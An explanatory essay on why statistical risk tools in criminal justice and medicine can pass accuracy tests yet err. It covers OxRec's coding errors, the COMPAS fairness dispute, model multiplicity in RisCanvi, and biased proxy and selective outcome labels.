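Three of the tool's four detention lengths are six months or longer, so long detention makes up a large part of the simulation. In the sample that Fazel and colleagues studied, only about 13% of people had been detained that long, while 41% had not been detained at all. The swap lowered scores for people detained six months or longer and raised them for people who had not been detained. If the people assessed since 2018 were a similar mix, the program may have overestimated risk more often than it underestimated it, contrary to the simulation.

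The 21% also combines the effects of coding errors and choices about method. The intended formula in the simulation included migration background, which the service had removed to avoid discrimination, so some of the differences would have remained even without coding errors.

Nobody knows how far the wrong scores affected advice or sentences. The Inspectorate did not study this, but it found 97 published court rulings that cite an OxRec estimate, all for general reoffending, the score with the larger errors. The responsible state secretary wrote in a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), that the effect on advice could not be established afterwards because nobody can reconstruct an officer's judgement. The government later told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that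 it knew of no case in which an algorithm's estimate had demonstrably led to an unjustly heavier punishment. That is little reassurance if nobody can trace the effects. The service could at least identify the people whose category was wrong by recalculating old scores wherever it has kept the answers.

### Why nobody noticed

The published validation could not have revealed the errors, because Fazel and colleagues ran the formula in their own statistical software. Later tests elsewhere could not have revealed them either. In *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023) found an AUC of 0.71 among 1,770 people, and then they too had to recalibrate the predictions. Their study supported the published formula, but Dutch officers were using a faulty version of it at the time.

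Even a test of the scores that officers received might have missed the swap if it had relied on the AUC. In both formulas, a higher total of weights means a higher risk, so using the wrong one changes the risk percentages given to people who were never detained but leaves their order, and so the AUC, unchanged. A calibration check would have been more likely to expose the inflated percentages. The Inspectorate found that the service had not arranged to repeat the validation after 2018.

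Fazel and colleagues had also found that very few non-detained people had a predicted risk of general reoffending above 50%. With the formulas swapped, more of them would have scored above 50%, so counting the high scores in this group might have alerted someone who knew the study, without waiting two years for outcomes.

Individual officers had little chance of noticing the error. An error of five percentage points cannot be detected from a single case, because a person either reoffends or does not, and officers often never learn the outcome. They saw the final percentage and category but not the weights used to calculate them. By contrast, the service's three tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences are tables that show officers the points for each answer. The Inspectorate found no errors in the code for those tools.

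Training also discouraged officers from doubting the score. A training podcast told them that their own judgement was no more reliable than a coin toss. It also suggested that if an officer considered someone a medium risk but OxRec rated them low, the officer could check whether the percentage was just below the cutoff for medium and adjust their professional judgement accordingly. The software displayed the score immediately before asking for the officer's final assessment, and automatically copied the score into the report.

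Officers could depart from the score if they gave reasons, and their final assessment matched it in 78% of cases. They might often have reached the same conclusion without the score, so this figure doesn't show how much they relied on it. Some of the five officers whom the Inspectorate interviewed gave OxRec as much weight as their own assessment, and said it could settle doubtful cases. A wrong score therefore had more opportunity to do harm than it did with the Pennsylvania judges who ignored their risk tool.

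None of the three Dutch probation organisations had a person or committee in charge of the algorithms, and their software tests were not good enough to catch the errors. In 2020 a law professor publicly criticised OxRec for possible ethnic profiling through the neighbourhood score, but the debate that followed did not lead anyone to inspect the code.

Unlike those of some commercial tools, the score's formulas and weights were public, and the defendant, the prosecutor and the judge could see the percentages in the advisory report. Anyone with the defendant's answers could in principle have recalculated the score. But doing so required statistical knowledge and a reason to suspect an error, and a plausible percentage on an official form gave little reason to suspect one.

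### Errors in two American tools

PATTERN, the risk tool of the US federal prison system, had comparable problems. Under the First Step Act of 2018, a prisoner's risk category helps determine whether time credits earned through prison programmes can lead to earlier release. A Justice Department review identified mathematical and human errors in the tool, and National Public Radio reported in 2022 that about 14,000 people had been placed in the wrong risk category. The consequences were more direct than in the Netherlands, because the law attaches benefits to the category and leaves less room for an officer's judgement.

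A New York parole board denied Glenn Rodriguez release in 2016, despite his strong record of rehabilitation, after a commercial tool called COMPAS rated him high risk. Rodriguez discovered that an official had entered a wrong answer to a question about his disciplinary record. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler has described how he could not show how much that answer had affected his score, because the company behind COMPAS treated the weights as a trade secret. He was released in 2017.

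Rodriguez's score was wrong because the program was given wrong information, so checking its code would not have helped him. He could spot the mistake because it concerned a fact about his own life. In the Netherlands, the program itself used the wrong formula. Defendants could look up the weights, but checking their answers on the form would not have revealed the error.

### Suspension and repair

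In July 2025, the Inspectorate told the heads of the three probation organisations about its first findings. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and, according to the ministry, made a few other unspecified changes. It stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report went to parliament. At the usual rate, officers would have used the tool roughly 25,000 times between the first warning and the suspension, including some uses after the correction.

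Members of parliament asked why the suspension had taken so long. The government replied, in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), that so many officers relied on the tool that the service first had to prepare new working arrangements to protect the quality of its advice. This is a practical reason for the delay, but it also shows how much the service had come to depend on a score it officially treated as a second opinion.

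Officers have continued to estimate the risk of reoffending without OxRec, using a structured questionnaire and review by colleagues. The service intends to bring the tool back, but the ministry has promised a full check of the software first, along with an investigation of whether the neighbourhood and income questions discriminate. The government's public register of algorithms lists the tool as "in development" and notes that the Dutch validation is being repeated (*OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, last changed on 16 February 2026). The state secretary promised to report to parliament on progress in autumn 2026.

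## Can a score pass an accuracy test and still treat people unequally or arbitrarily?

A tool like OxRec can follow its specification exactly and predict fairly well overall, yet make more mistakes about one group than another. It can also give someone a rating that an equally accurate formula would reverse. The best-known dispute over unequal error rates concerns COMPAS, the commercial tool that rated Glenn Rodriguez high risk.

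### COMPAS in Broward County

Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. Some other courts consult it at sentencing, a use that the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered in *State v. Loomis*. The software scores each person's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10 and labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) compares two people arrested for petty theft in the county. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with four juvenile misdemeanours, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter, and scored 8. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old with convictions for armed robbery, had shoplifted $86 worth of tools, and scored 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, while Prater was in prison for stealing thousands of dollars' worth of electronics.

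A single pair proves little, so the reporters, from the news organisation ProPublica, also obtained the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, they kept the people scored before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, although arrest is an imperfect measure of crime. They then compared errors for 7,214 people, treating anyone with a medium or high score as flagged.

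| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did, it failed to flag white defendants far more often than Black defendants. A standard accuracy test would not have revealed this, even with separate results for each race. ProPublica calculated a measure similar to the AUC and found nearly the same value for both groups, 62.3% for Black defendants and 62.5% for white defendants.

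ProPublica also estimated that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same age and sex, with the same criminal record and later reoffending. This estimate is weaker evidence than the error rates because it depends on adjusting correctly for age, the strongest influence on the scores. People under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged people to get a medium or high score, which may explain much of Borden's score of 8.

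*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects a mistake in the dataset. ProPublica kept too many reoffenders, which raised the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The correction barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. But the mistake made the flags look more reliable than they were. ProPublica reported that 61% of flagged people reoffended. With the same error rates and a reoffending rate of 36.2%, the figure would be about 52%.

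### Why both sides could be right

The company behind COMPAS, then called Northpointe and now equivant, reanalysed the data. Its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion that the scores are racially biased. The company's main argument was that a flag meant nearly the same thing for both groups, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended. Statisticians call this predictive parity.

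Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed that COMPAS roughly had this property. It was also approximately calibrated by race, so that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Chouldechova then showed that predictive parity makes unequal error rates unavoidable when one group reoffends more often than the other. The proof rests on an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

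FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, PPV is the positive predictive value, and p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders the score does not flag.

Suppose 51% of a group of 1,000 people reoffend, and a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 for that group. The score flags 65% of the 510 reoffenders, or about 332 people. With a PPV of 0.6, every six correct flags come with four wrong ones, so the score also flags about 221 of the 490 people who do not reoffend. Its false positive rate is therefore 45%.

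In a second group of 1,000 people, 39% reoffend, and the PPV and FNR are the same as in the first group. The score flags about 254 of the 390 reoffenders and 169 of the 610 others, a false positive rate of 28%. The gap in false positive rates comes entirely from the difference in base rates.

A designer can only choose which measure is unequal between the groups. To cut the first group's false positive rate to 28% while keeping its flags equally reliable, the score would have to miss 60% of that group's reoffenders instead of 35%. Making both error rates equal across the groups would make flags less reliable in the second group. With a false positive rate of 32% and a false negative rate of 37% in both groups, 67% of flagged people in the first group would reoffend, compared with 56% in the second.

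Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for scores that are probabilities, with no cutoff. They set three conditions:

1. The score is calibrated within each group.
2. People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
3. People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

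All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. Let *x* be the average score of people who do not reoffend and *y* the average score of those who do. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate *p*, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, which rearranges to (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*). If two groups have different base rates but the same *x* and *y*, this equation can hold for both only when *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction.

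Relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much, because a score can nearly meet all three only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem also applies to judges' own estimates of risk, so a court cannot avoid the conflict by abandoning scores.

### Which measure should count?

Which group a model appears biased against can depend on how fairness is measured. In *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, Joshi (2025) fitted four models to US data on reoffending. Among people who did not reoffend, the most accurate model wrongly flagged Black people 5.4 percentage points more often than white people. But its predictions that someone would not reoffend were correct 1.2 points more often for white people, which Joshi counts as bias against white people.

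Defenders of COMPAS give priority to calibration, which means that a score of 7 indicates the same risk whatever the defendant's race. Without it, a judge would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently according to race. But a very crude score can be calibrated. A tool that gave everyone in a neighbourhood the local reoffending rate could meet this standard, yet it would flag harmless people because of what their neighbours do.

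COMPAS also failed this standard when ProPublica compared men and women. Of the women with high scores, 47.5% reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

Supporters of equal error rates focus on defendants who would not reoffend. Chouldechova calculates how unequal rates affect these defendants if a flag brings a harsher penalty. If flagged people spend 12 months longer in custody, then at the rates ProPublica found, Black defendants who would not reoffend would spend an average of 2.6 months longer there than white defendants who would not reoffend, even though the score is calibrated.

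One objection to comparing false positive rates is that a group's rate depends on who is in the group. If police arrested more Black people who posed little risk, the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall, because most of them would not be flagged and would not reoffend, but nobody already in the group would be better off. A court could equalize the rates by setting a different cutoff for each race, but it would then treat people with the same estimated risk differently. The other option is to use less information, which makes the score worse at telling high-risk people from low-risk people in both groups.

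Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and argues that the effect of a score depends on how it is used. This seems the most useful position for a court, because it focuses on the harm each mistake does. If a high score leads to detention, someone wrongly rated high-risk can lose a job or a home. If it leads to an offer of treatment, missing someone who needed it may be the worse mistake.

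In *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, Green rejects the search for a fair score. Green argues that these tools do not make decisions objective, because officials still use discretion at many points, and that the tools are a poor way to challenge incarceration. The small effects in Kentucky and Virginia support that doubt. But courts without scores still have to predict behaviour, and most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

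### Two inputs did as well as COMPAS

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested whether COMPAS predicted reoffending better than people with no training. They showed online participants short descriptions of 1,000 Broward County defendants, listing age, sex, charge and criminal record. Twenty participants judged each defendant, and the majority view counted as the crowd's prediction. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), the crowd was right 67% of the time and COMPAS 65.2%, a difference that chance could explain.

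A simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions was also about as accurate as COMPAS. The crowd's errors showed significant racial disparities too, as expected from the identity.

In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant said Dressel and Farid were wrong to describe COMPAS as using 137 inputs. It said the risk score uses only six, and that most of the others measure a person's needs. That makes the result less surprising, but it also shows how little outsiders knew about COMPAS's formula. The company also objected that nobody had tested the two-input formula on a separate population. That criticism was fair, although a formula with two weights has little room to overfit thousands of records.

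Later work shows that untrained people generally don't predict reoffending as well as statistical models do. Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, treated the share of participants who predicted reoffending as the crowd's estimate of the risk. These estimates were overconfident, with too many near 0% or 100%, and even a plain logistic regression was better calibrated.

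Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and again found people and COMPAS about equally accurate. But the participants had the advantage of a short list of the most predictive facts and immediate feedback on every answer, which judges usually lack. Only 11% of defendants were later arrested for a violent crime. When the task was to predict those arrests, participants without feedback were right 60% of the time and COMPAS 89%. A rule that predicted no violent arrests would also have scored 89%, so the gap is better evidence that people overestimate risk than that COMPAS predicts well.

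Another test by Lin and colleagues gives better evidence for statistical models. They added ten facts, on topics such as work and drug use, to the descriptions of people in a southwestern state. The half that participants ranked riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison, barely above the 50% expected by chance. An established risk tool reached 74%, and a newly fitted regression reached 80%.

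Dressel and Farid found that inputs beyond age and criminal record added almost nothing to accuracy in the Broward County data. Extra inputs can help where they carry new information, but a court should ask for evidence that they improve accuracy before accepting a complicated or secret formula, because, as advocates of interpretable models emphasise, a simple one is easier to check.

### Equally accurate models can disagree about a person

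The crowd and COMPAS were about equally accurate, but according to Dartmouth they agreed on only 69.2% of the 1,000 defendants. For the other 308, the prediction would depend on which one a county used. The accuracy figures imply that the crowd was right about roughly 163 of these people and COMPAS about 145.

Many different models can be equally accurate, which researchers call model multiplicity. Two such models make the same number of mistakes, but they can make them about different people. If each is wrong about 30 people in 100, they agree about everyone when those are the same 30 people and disagree about 60 when their mistakes don't overlap. Models with nearly equal accuracy are easy to produce. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* reports an experiment that generated 350 nearly optimal logistic regressions from six yes-or-no facts in the Broward County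 data.

An analyst can find unequal errors in a single model by comparing its predictions with the outcomes in each group, as ProPublica did. Finding arbitrariness of this kind requires building other, equally accurate models and comparing their predictions person by person, because one model's accuracy, whether overall or for a subgroup, doesn't show whether another model would have rated a particular person differently.

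### Conflicting predictions in Catalan prisons

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) makes this comparison for RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. RisCanvi is a logistic regression with 43 inputs. Prison staff consider its low, medium or high rating in evaluations that inform decisions about parole and prison conditions.

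The study covered 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. A person counted as reoffending only if they returned to prison within five years to serve a sentence for a new crime. Officials had previously judged this case by case, so Singh and Castillo turned the legal rules into a program and checked its results against official labels for releases from 2010 to 2015. They fitted new models to releases up to 2018 and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% returned to prison.

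The new models were simple points tables in which signs of rehabilitation could never raise a person's score. Singh and Castillo searched for tables with error rates within about one percentage point of the lowest they had found, and kept those with the smallest gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. This left 78 tables with considerably different weights.

All 78 models gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of the people in the test. The other 30%, about 560 people, received conflicting predictions, and most of them were close to the cutoff. Choosing models with small gaps between groups therefore did not remove the arbitrariness for individuals.

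The tables could have disagreed much more. Two tables chosen at random agreed about a person 91% of the time, so in many of the contested cases only a minority of tables dissented. A typical table of this kind was wrong about 35% of people in the test. If 78 such tables had spread their mistakes as evenly as possible, two chosen at random would have agreed only 54% of the time. Earlier studies found more disagreement in the COMPAS data, and Singh and Castillo suggest that their additional requirements may have limited how much the tables could disagree.

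They propose giving each person the lowest score from any of the 78 tables, so that the prison flags someone only if every table does. They base this on *favor rei*, the legal principle of resolving doubt in favour of the accused. An overestimate harms the prisoner, who usually has no way to discover that an equally good model would have given a lower score.

| Method | False positive rate | False negative rate | Correct predictions |
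|---|---|---|---|
| Existing RisCanvi model | 5.2% | 84.3% | 71.5% |
| One new points table, on average | 43.0% | 17.0% | 64.6% |
| Lowest score from 78 tables | 27.8% | 31.1% | 71.2% |

The lowest-score rule would have wrongly flagged about 200 fewer people in the test than one new table, and missed about 75 more who returned to prison. The rule is lenient only compared with the other new models. The existing model flags so few people that it would have wrongly flagged about 300 fewer than the lowest-score rule and missed about 290 more who returned. The existing model's accuracy of 71.5% is hardly better than the 71% a prison would get by flagging nobody.

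Some of the improvement may not come from multiplicity. For releases from 2015 to 2018, the training data included only people who had returned to prison, because the others had not yet been out for five years. This probably made the new tables overestimate risk, and any rule that lowers scores would partly correct that. Raising the cutoff of a single table might achieve much of the same benefit.

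The proposal also requires someone to decide which models are good enough to count. Adding another model can lower people's scores but never raise them, so a lenient standard would eventually clear nearly everyone. With a strict standard, the rule would give prisoners some protection they now lack. Singh and Castillo cite press reports of prosecutors who opposed parole by quoting high RisCanvi scores, even though prison staff had lowered those scores and explained why. If the prison resolved the doubt before issuing a score, prosecutors would have no higher number to quote.

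## What if the outcome used in the test is the wrong one?

A test on past cases treats the recorded outcome as the truth. For example, ProPublica and its critics judged COMPAS against arrests, and Singh and Castillo judged RisCanvi against returns to prison. The record may be only a proxy label, or it may have gaps because of selective labels. A model can then do well in the test by reproducing the record's faults.

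### Cost in place of illness

Many US hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so commercial software helps choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used tool at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

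The tool did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the next year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The tool looked fair by calibration, the standard that defenders of COMPAS prefer.

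Obermeyer and colleagues also had the patients' diagnoses and laboratory results. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes and higher blood pressure than white patients with the same score. Yet Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, perhaps because they had more difficulty getting care or less trust in doctors. A model that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

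The researchers then simulated a programme without this gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model would probably achieve less, because the simulation used how healthy patients turned out to be, which a model can only estimate. Three new models, fitted to the same inputs but with different labels, give a better idea of what is feasible.

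| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. But anyone who compared the models by how well they predicted cost would have chosen the one built to predict cost. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used tools, including this one, that way, so even an independent test used the wrong outcome.

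Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same score as white patients by 84%.

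### Arrest in place of crime

Most validation studies of justice tools count a new arrest or conviction as reoffending, and no laboratory result exists to check that measure against. Many crimes are never reported to the police. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey estimate that only about two in five violent victimizations in the US in 2019 were reported, by victims or others. Using convictions instead excludes some mistaken arrests, but it misses more offences and makes the outcome depend on prosecutors and courts as well as the police.

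Unequal policing can make a biased score look accurate. In a hypothetical example, two districts each have 1,000 people on release, and the same number reoffend in both, but police arrest 60% of the offenders in the first district and 30% in the second.

| | Heavily policed district | Lightly policed district |
|---|---|---|
| People on release | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Commit a new offence | 400 | 400 |
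| Have a new arrest | 240 | 120 |
| Risk according to the score | 24% | 12% |

The score uses only the person's district. It is perfectly calibrated when tested against arrests and has an AUC of 0.60, not far below the values for some real tools. Its AUC for offending is 0.50, no better than guessing. More arrest records from the same districts would only confirm the results for arrests.

Real tools also use a person's past arrests, and adding the district can then make predictions of crime worse. Suppose two people each have three past arrests, but police make an arrest for 60% of offences in one person's district and 30% in the other's. Three arrests suggest about five offences in the first district and about ten in the second. The person from the heavily policed district has probably offended less, but a model fitted to arrests gives that person the higher risk, because a new arrest is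 more likely there. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Under fairly mild conditions, developers should leave out an input if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is linked to more arrests but less crime, or the reverse.

They also examined 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. Nobody could observe who had reoffended, so they simulated reoffending under different assumptions. A model without location predicted crime better than one with it if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record. If those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend, the model with location did better. Arrest data cannot establish which assumption is right, so a developer who includes a neighbourhood question, as OxRec's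 did, is relying on a belief about crime that the validation does not test.

Using arrests as the outcome can bias a tool in favour of Black defendants as well as against them. Fogliato and colleagues studied about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 states, and found that police made an arrest in 56% of those with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black one. Much of the gap came from where the incidents happened. In Tennessee, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis and 54% in Nashville, with similar rates for both races within each city. Memphis accounted for half of the state's incidents with Black offenders, so a tool fitted to Tennessee arrests would tend to underestimate violence in Memphis. Evidence on drug offences points to the opposite bias, so no single correction for race would fix both errors. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research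 in Seattle in which concentrated policing led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same.

Missed hearings are a better label than new arrests, because the court itself records who is absent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recommend placing more confidence in studies that use them. Their advice favours the part of the PSA that predicts failure to appear over the part that predicts new arrests.

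### People whose outcomes nobody saw

Even if the outcome is measured perfectly for people who are released, it is missing for people in jail. Suppose 1,000 arrested people have identical court data, so a bail tool must give them all the same score. At the hearings, judges learn that 300 of them have nowhere stable to live, which isn't in the data. If released, half of these 300 would miss court, compared with 10% of the other 700. The judges jail 200 of the 300 and release everyone else.

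Of the 800 people released, 120 miss court (70 from the larger group and 50 from the smaller one), or 15%. A tool that predicts 15% passes the test perfectly. If the court released all 1,000, however, 220 would miss court, or 22%. A tool that correctly predicted 22% would appear to overestimate the risk by seven percentage points, so a court comparing the two tools would choose the one that underestimates it.

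The size of the error follows from a simple formula:

error = share jailed × (rate among the jailed if released − rate among the released)

Here it is 0.2 × (50% − 15%), or seven points. The court never observes the rate among the jailed, so the tool's apparent accuracy depends on the rate one assumes.

| Assumed rate among the 200 jailed people | Rate if the court released all 1,000 | Error of a tool that predicts 15% |
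|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 3 points too high |
| 15% | 15% | None |
| 50% | 22% | 7 points too low |
| 100% | 32% | 17 points too low |

The second row would be correct if judges had jailed people for something irrelevant, such as their manner in court. Who is missing from the data also depends on money, not just on what judges know. As Liu and colleagues point out, judges often set bail, and people who cannot pay it may stay in jail. The released group then differs from the jailed one in both wealth and risk.

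Hospitals have the same problem. A model that predicts heart attacks may have outcome data only for patients whom a doctor chose to test (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022, *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*).

### Estimating the missing outcomes

The simplest fix is to assume that jailed people would have behaved like released people with the same score, as Stevenson and Doleac did in their Virginia simulations. This works only if the decision-makers knew nothing relevant beyond the recorded facts. In the invented court, it would give 15%, which is the wrong answer.

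A more cautious repair is to report a range. With no assumptions, the share of the 1,000 people who would miss court lies between 12% and 32%. Rambachan and colleagues let analysts narrow this range by stating how much the unobserved group could plausibly differ from the observed one. If an analyst assumed that jailed people would miss court between one and three times as often as released people, the range would be 15% to 21%. The true figure of 22% falls just outside that range because the analyst slightly underestimated what the judges knew.

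In loan data from an Australian bank, a credit score seemed more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. Rambachan and colleagues also used the method in reverse, calculating how large the hidden difference between approved and other applicants would have to be for this gap to disappear. Readers could then judge whether a difference that large was believable. Lenders sometimes fill in the missing outcomes by checking whether a rejected applicant defaulted on another loan, but that outcome is also a proxy, so this only helps if the two outcomes are closely related.

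Comparing lenient and strict judges, as Kleinberg and colleagues did in New York, provides real outcomes for some people like those the stricter judges jailed. Suppose a more lenient judge receives 1,000 similar people and jails only 100 of the 300 without stable housing. Of the 900 released, 170 miss court. That is 100 more releases and 50 more missed hearings than in the stricter court. The 50% rate among these additional releases shows that the stricter court jailed people who were much riskier than their scores suggested. Only 100 outcomes are still unknown, so the possible rate of missed hearings for the whole group narrows to between 17% and 27%.

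This repair has its own assumptions. The judges must receive similar cases, which random assignment can ensure. They must also affect missed hearings only by releasing or jailing people. If the lenient judge also orders text reminders, the comparison mixes the effect of the reminders with the effect of release. The 50% figure describes the people the stricter judge jailed only if the lenient judge would release everyone the stricter judge releases. Rambachan and colleagues consider that particularly unlikely, since judges can disagree about who is dangerous as well as about how many people to jail.

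Some defendants are never released by any judge. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of defendants who are ineligible for bail, for whom even the most lenient judge's records contain no outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues handled such cases by repeating their simulation under several assumptions about how these people would behave. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes another approach, which is to assume the bad outcome wherever decision-makers consistently reject a case. The test then treats their shared opinion as correct, so it can't detect a mistake they all make.

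More advanced statistical methods still require such assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) again gives ranges when decision-makers have information that isn't in the data. A single estimate requires assuming that the recorded facts explain who was selected, apart from chance, and that everyone had some chance of selection.

### Does COMPAS predict anything beyond youth?

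Young defendants get higher COMPAS scores and are also arrested more often, so a score that mostly measured youth could still pass an accuracy test. Coston (2026) proposes a check for this in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. Discriminant validity, a term from psychology, means that a measure tracks its intended target better than it tracks something else. For COMPAS, the test is whether the score predicts a new arrest within two years better than it predicts that the person is under 25.

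Coston converted the scores into two sets of probabilities, one for a new arrest and one for being under 25, using separate data to calibrate each. Coston then measured how far each probability was from the truth for every defendant. COMPAS would pass only if its errors about age were larger than its errors about arrest by more than chance could explain.

COMPAS failed the test with a p-value close to 1, so the data gave no sign that the score predicted a new arrest better than it predicted whether the defendant was under 25. A second test compared predicting arrest with predicting whether the defendant was Black, and COMPAS failed narrowly, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. The AUCs were close, at 0.70 for a new arrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black.

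Coston treats a failed test as inconclusive, because too little data can also cause a failure. A pass would not have proved much either, since arrest is a doubtful measure of crime and the data exclude people who stayed in jail.

Another weakness of the age result is that rare characteristics are easier to predict with small average errors, and being under 25 is rarer than a new arrest. Even in the top tenth of scores, only a third of defendants were under 25. If 20% of all defendants are under 25 and 45% have a new arrest, a useless score that is the same for everyone has an average squared error of 0.16 for age and 0.25 for arrest, so it would seem to predict youth better. Calibrating the probabilities separately does not remove this advantage. The comparison with race is more informative because about half of the defendants were Black, which is close to the share with a new arrest. For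 age, a more direct test would compare defendants of the same age to see whether those with higher scores are arrested more often.

### When the error changes the decision

Every measurement is imperfect, and courts and hospitals could test nothing if they had to wait for a perfect one. Some errors in the record also do little harm. If police arrested 45% of offenders of every kind in every district, everyone's risk of arrest would be 45% of their risk of offending. The ranking would still be right, so a probation service with 100 places for the riskiest people would choose the same 100. But a court that detained everyone with a risk above 30% would release a person with a 40% risk of offending, because their risk would appear to be 18%.

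The model ranks people in the wrong order when the error in the recorded outcome varies with something the model can detect, such as the district or a patient's access to care. Whether this matters depends on the decision. Future cost is the right label for a hospital planning its budget, but the same predictions become biased only when the hospital uses them to decide who needs a nurse.

With selective labels, the share of defendants jailed limits how much the missing outcomes can change the overall rate. If a court jails 2% of defendants, the change is at most two percentage points. But judges may jail a much larger share of defendants with high scores, so the uncertainty is likely to be greatest for the people for whom the score matters most.

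An institution can't discover a biased label by studying the same records more closely. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* recommends comparing the label with other health outcomes or having experts re-examine a sample of cases. Hospitals can often do this, but courts seldom have a second measure of crime. Even in hospitals, doctors dispute the definition of some conditions, such as sepsis.

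When no better label is available, developers can still choose the inputs more carefully. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues fitted two models to predict cost, using a synthetic version of the data from Obermeyer and colleagues. One model used all 150 inputs, and the other used only the 128 about current health, leaving out past spending and demographics. The smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, regardless of how many places the programme had, and enrolled more Black patients.

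## Why do medical models that pass their tests fail in other hospitals?

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model did well in its developer's tests and poorly in most independent ones. The model is a regression formula that Epic fitted to more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations from 2018 and 2019 at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63.

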